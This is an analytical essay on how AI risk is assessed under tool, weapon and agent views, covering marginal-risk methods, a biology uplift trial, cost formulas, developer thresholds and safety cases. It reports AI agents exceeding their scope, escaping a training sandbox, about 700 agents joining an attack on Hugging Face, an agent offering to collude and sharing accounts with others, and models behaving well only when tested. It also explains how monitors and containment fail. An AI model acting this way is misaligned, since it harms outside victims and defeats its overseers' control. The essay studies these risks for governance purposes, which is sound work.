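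China has reportedly begun to restrict AI exports as well. Depending on what they cover, its restrictions could do more than American ones to prolong the closed models' lead, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The News International reported in early December that DeepSeek was setting limits on its open models as fears about safety grew. A company may limit its models to prevent attacks, to obey its government or to start charging for them, and these motives are hard for outsiders to tell apart. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights for any of these reasons, the estimate of four to seven months would no longer be reliable.

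The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government agreed to limit its own models. The incident channel may be more useful than the dialogue, because an agent that escaped from an American laboratory into a Chinese power company's network would look much like an American attack. A government told within an hour that the intruder was a runaway test would have less reason to retaliate, provided that the laboratory had noticed the escape and the government believed the explanation.

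## How risk is assessed under each view

Before a government holds back a model or a company stops a test, someone has to estimate how much harm the system is likely to do. What they count depends on whether they see AI as a tool, a weapon or an agent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser, so the categories don't come only from people who expect AI to escape control.

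| Category | What it includes | View it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons | Tool view for common crimes, weapon view for attacks that could kill many people or shut down a power grid |
| Malfunctions | Invented facts, faulty code, bad advice, loss of control | Tool view for ordinary unreliability, agent view for loss of control |
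| Systemic risks | Lost jobs, weaker critical thinking, too much trust in AI | Tool view |

A person supplies the intent in every kind of malicious use, and the damage decides whether a case looks more like misuse of a tool or use of a weapon. A chatbot that invents a court case is a defective product, whereas loss of control is the main fear of people who see AI as an agent. Systemic risks arise when millions of people use AI much as its makers intended. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" in a different sense.)

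The incidents of 2026 fit these categories badly. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems couldn't do this. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly refute that conclusion, because people regained control. But breaking into a company that nobody had named as a target isn't ordinary unreliability either. In its complaint, California counts more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI "lost control" of agents, which must be a much weaker sense of the phrase. Figures for loss of control are comparable only when their sources use the phrase in the same sense.

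### Marginal risk

If people supply the intent, an assessor needs to know how much AI adds to the harm they could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk, and compares open-weight models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. If a model explains something about a virus that Wikipedia also explains, the answer adds almost no risk, even if it is alarming to read.

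They propose six steps:

1. Name the attackers, their resources and their method.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes the harm more likely or worse.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They then assessed two cases themselves. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had programs for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone, and nobody could recall the copies.

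The judgement about software flaws rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview has since made that doubtful, so somebody should repeat the assessment. The method also has limits that a new assessment wouldn't remove. Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and they note that their steps can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Marginal risk therefore helps to assess AI as a tool or a weapon, but it doesn't cover an agent that acts without an attacker directing it.

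Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the harm from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Applying marginal risk to these factors gives a simple formula for the harm that AI adds in a year:

extra harm = N × a × Δp × D

N is the number of people able to try, a is the number of attempts each makes per year, Δp is the uplift, or increase in the chance of success, and D is the damage from one success. Researchers often report uplift as a ratio.

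This version assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. AI may also bring in new attackers, let each attack more often and help them choose richer victims. If AI raised all four factors by 20 percent, expected harm would rise to 2.07 times its old level (1.2^4), while a test of success rates alone would show an increase of 20 percent. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that no single factor dominated. The AI of the time increased the risk in seven of them. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, partly because their experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers. Researchers can't measure that number in a laboratory, as they can success rates.

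People who see AI as a weapon can use the same formula with different numbers. Suppose one model leads to 10,000 extra frauds a year that cost $1,000 each, while another adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion. Both add $10 million a year on average. Banks can absorb the frauds and learn from them, but a country that suffers the attack bears the full $10 billion loss. This gives supporters of the weapon view good reason to give the worst cases extra weight. Those cases also have the least data, because most of them have never happened.

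### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on uplift in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus isn't known to cause disease. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters. Participants had to work out the methods themselves over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

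Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is one person, so it could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. Combining the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes 1, so AI may have made no difference or made success less likely.

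The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, people with AI thought it had helped them less than they had believed in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that they were missing something.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. But so few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Newer models may also help more, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

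An invented example shows what such an estimate means for risk. Suppose ten people a year attempt something dangerous, once each, and each has a 1 percent chance of success without AI. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, the extra successes each year are:

10 × 0.01 × (1.42 − 1) = 0.042

That is about 0.04 a year, or one extra success every 24 years. The low estimate of 0.74 gives −0.026, meaning that AI prevents some successes, perhaps by misleading beginners. The high estimate of 2.62 gives 0.162, or one extra success every six years. If each success did $1 billion of damage, AI would add $42 million a year to the expected harm, with a range from −$26 million to $162 million.

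The example applies an estimate for one task to a whole project, and the two can differ greatly. If a project took five tasks with independent outcomes and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be 5.8 times as likely to succeed (1.42^5). But the same talented people may succeed at every task with or without AI, and then the uplifts don't multiply. For the three central tasks together, the researchers estimated an uplift of only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, while multiplication would have given 2.9.

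Even that figure doesn't cover a complete project. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to join the tasks into one process. Somebody working in secret would also have to get the materials and set up a laboratory. The trial didn't test how much AI would help with these steps.

### Harm from an agent's own actions

For an agent that acts without direction, nobody has to want the harm. The formula therefore counts runs instead of attackers:

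expected harm = R × q × c × D

The expected harm per year is R × q × c × D, where R is the number of runs in a year, q is the share of runs in which the agent takes an out-of-scope action, c is the chance that containment then fails, and D is the damage when it does. Risk therefore grows with ordinary use. If a company's customers start twice as many agents, the expected harm doubles even if the number of criminals stays the same.

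AISI found agents acting against real people in a set of runs in July. Agents went out of scope in 10 of the 122 runs, which gives one estimate of q, 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. Suppose a company starts 10,000 runs a year, containment fails 1 percent of the time, and each failure costs $100,000. At AISI's rate, the expected harm is $820,000 a year (10,000 × 0.082 × 0.01 × $100,000), with an interval of $450,000 to $1.44 million.

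That interval covers only chance variation in 122 runs. The 8.2 percent is also an average over seven models, and most companies use one or two. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with an interval of 11 to 35 percent). Five of the other models never did so in 44 combined runs, although that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent.

The company in this example shouldn't use AISI's rate, because AISI ran its agents without the developers' filters, on the open internet and sometimes with faulty instructions. Few customers would recreate those conditions. If ordinary software and instructions cut the rate to less than a hundredth of AISI's, as they did when OpenAI reran its own hacking test, the expected harm would fall below $8,200. The difference in settings therefore matters far more than the statistical uncertainty, which spans a factor of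 about three.

Even tests run without normal safeguards produce very different results. In AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 1 of 35 runs, or about 3 percent. OpenAI gave its models an obvious temptation by setting out decoys to see whether they would attack forbidden systems. Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. That is about 20 times the rate in AISI's exercise.

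Real use isn't always safer than testing. Customers may give an agent passwords that no test would include, or leave it running for weeks. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at recognising tests, so a model could behave well only during tests. AISI said it couldn't yet estimate how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

### Whether containment works

AISI found no resulting harm, but this doesn't mean that c was close to zero. The agents had open access to the internet, so no technical barrier kept them from reaching their targets. A volunteer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

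OpenAI has since tested its new monitoring on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after it knew what the attack looked like, so a test on an incident the designers had never seen would be more convincing.

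An alert also does not contain an escape until somebody acts on it. In the September escape, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, yet the training run reportedly continued for two hours. If a company detects 95 percent of escapes and stops 80 percent of those in time, it still fails to contain 24 percent of escapes (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). Perfect detection would reduce this only to 20 percent, so the company would do better to speed up its response.

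### Why 1,200 copies are not 1,200 separate risks

Multiplying the number of runs by the incident rate gives a reasonable average, but it doesn't show how the incidents are spread over time. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 8.2 percent chance of going out of scope, about 98 would do so, and the number would almost always be between 70 and 130. On the message board at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

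The comparison is only an illustration, because the models and settings differed from AISI's. It doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other, since each one might have been far more likely to misbehave in OpenAI's test. Better evidence of influence is that hundreds of agents dropped other projects after one of them posted a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Something similar happened on a small scale at AISI, where one agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts. AISI's 122 runs were therefore not fully independent either, which makes the interval of 4.5 to 14.4 percent too narrow.

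Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they act independently, about ten misbehave each day, and hardly ever more than 25. If they all copy each other, none misbehave on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 misbehave on the other day. The average is ten a day in both cases, but a security team that can deal with 25 agents at once could handle the independent agents and not the 1,000 misbehaving together. Someone who tested the copying agents for one day would probably see nothing wrong.

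### Developers' thresholds

Most AI companies test whether a model has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold, rather than calculating expected harm. METR proposed such rules in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as ways to keep risk at an acceptable level. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated such rules in 2025.

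OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model is High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must also reduce them sufficiently during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", as OpenAI put it in September.

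| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's judgement on cybersecurity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra, before release | Couldn't rule out Critical | Not released |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, the first model at this level | General release began on 3 September, with stronger protections |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | A small group of vetted customers |
| 5 November | GPT-5.6 Cyber, an earlier model | High | All customers of a programme for authorised security work |

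The August entry comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the release of Astra from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and the November entries from CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, three and a half weeks before it decided that Astra had reached it. This precautionary approach makes sense when tests are slow, because waiting for proof would have left a dangerous model with weaker protection. It also means that a precautionary label doesn't prove what a model can do.

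A threshold of this kind mainly measures what a model can do. The phrase about a person guiding each step describes whether a model can work alone, not whether it would attack anyone without being asked. In OpenAI's decoy tests, the higher-rated Astra kept to its task, while the less capable Sol often didn't. The US government's classified benchmark also mainly measures capability.

Thresholds are easier to set in cybersecurity than in biology. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that they suit cybersecurity because whether a flaw exists and whether a model exploits it are both yes-or-no questions. In biology, the result also depends on the person doing the lab work, as the trial with novices showed.

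Murray and colleagues object that companies using thresholds don't measure risk itself, so they can't tell how much their safeguards reduce it. For example, The National CIO Review reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in tests of ways to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many attackers try, what they do with the answer, and how quickly OpenAI bans them.

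OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit that all developers could share, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower scores mean better predictions, and developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they were better at monitoring what AI does. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and that important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8.

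Perplexity is a closer measure of ability than training compute, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity without using more compute. But Pachocki acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, which leaves its perplexity unchanged. Companies also use different test data, so they would have to agree on a common set before their scores could be compared. No other developer had publicly agreed to the plan when he proposed it in November.

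OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the summer's incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally, which might get around oversight. A threshold for hacking skill doesn't measure that risk, which comes from the model acting as an agent.

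### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A company must argue that its own platform is safe rather than only comply with a list of rules.

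A safety case for a hacking test might claim that the test won't harm anyone outside the company. Three further claims could support this: the agents can't reach the internet, staff will notice within 15 minutes if they do, and staff will then stop every run within ten minutes. Each needs evidence, such as an attempt by outside experts to break out of the sandbox or an unannounced drill. OpenAI's staff had let testing continue after the alarm on 27 June, so a reviewer who knew this would have had reason to reject the claim that staff would stop every run.

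The developer usually writes the safety argument. It knows more about the system than any reviewer, but it also wants to release its product. The argument is most likely to fail where several barriers depend on the same assumption. If three barriers each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, all three fail at once 0.1 percent of the time. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a single mistake that disables all of them, such as a network setting that lets agents out and cuts off the monitoring, the risk rises to about 5 percent, roughly 50 times as high.

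OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. A safety case would have to show that such layers don't all depend on one assumption. It would also apply only to the context it was written for, so a developer would need a new one before giving an AI that sorts invoices access to a company's bank account.

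### The cost of each mistake

Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". How cautious governments should be depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do.

A company that mistakes an agent for a tool will check its customers but not its own software, which saves it money. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on computing, an escaped agent would do $20 million of damage, and monitoring would prevent half of such escapes. Monitoring would cost $200,000 a year and be worthwhile if the chance of an escape were above 2 percent a year. But if people outside the company would suffer nine-tenths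 of the damage and couldn't recover their losses, the company would gain from monitoring only if the chance were above 20 percent. When the chance is between 2 and 20 percent, a company that considers only its own costs will leave its agents unmonitored, even though monitoring them would be better for the world.

When a government mistakes a tool for a weapon and restricts it, the people who lose access are harmed. In the hypothetical case of ten dangerous attempts a year, AI added $42 million to the expected annual harm, or $3.5 million a month. On this central estimate, a ban that prevented all of that harm but cost 10,000 legitimate users $500 a month each, or $5 million in total, would do more harm than good. On the high estimate, the ban would prevent $13.5 million of harm a month and be worthwhile, while on the low estimate it would prevent none. The trial's results are too uncertain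 to show whether the ban is worthwhile, even when every other number is assumed. If attackers could switch to another model, the ban would be worth less on any of these estimates.

Restricting a security tool also leaves flaws unrepaired. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious flaws in Firefox and helped develop working attacks for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. If a government had completely banned the model, the people who repair those flaws could not have used it. Giving it first to vetted customers avoids much of this problem, although small organisations may find it hard to qualify.

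Even without a ban, safeguards can block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might do this, even to work unrelated to security. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is harmful, and a filter catches 91.5 percent of those but wrongly stops 2 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it stops 915 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so more than 95 percent of the requests it stops are harmless.

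Governments can lift a restriction, as the United States did with Fable 5 after 18 days, but nobody can take back stolen data or published weights. This favours caution when the possible damage is large and permanent. However, restrictions can also do lasting damage, as they did when American companies built weak encryption for export.

The precautions also differ in the harm they do when they prove unnecessary. Monitoring an agent that turns out to be harmless wastes some computing and interrupts some work, but customers can keep using it, whereas withholding a model that turns out to be an ordinary tool deprives them of everything it could have done. A regulator therefore needs stronger evidence to ban a model than to require its developer to monitor it.
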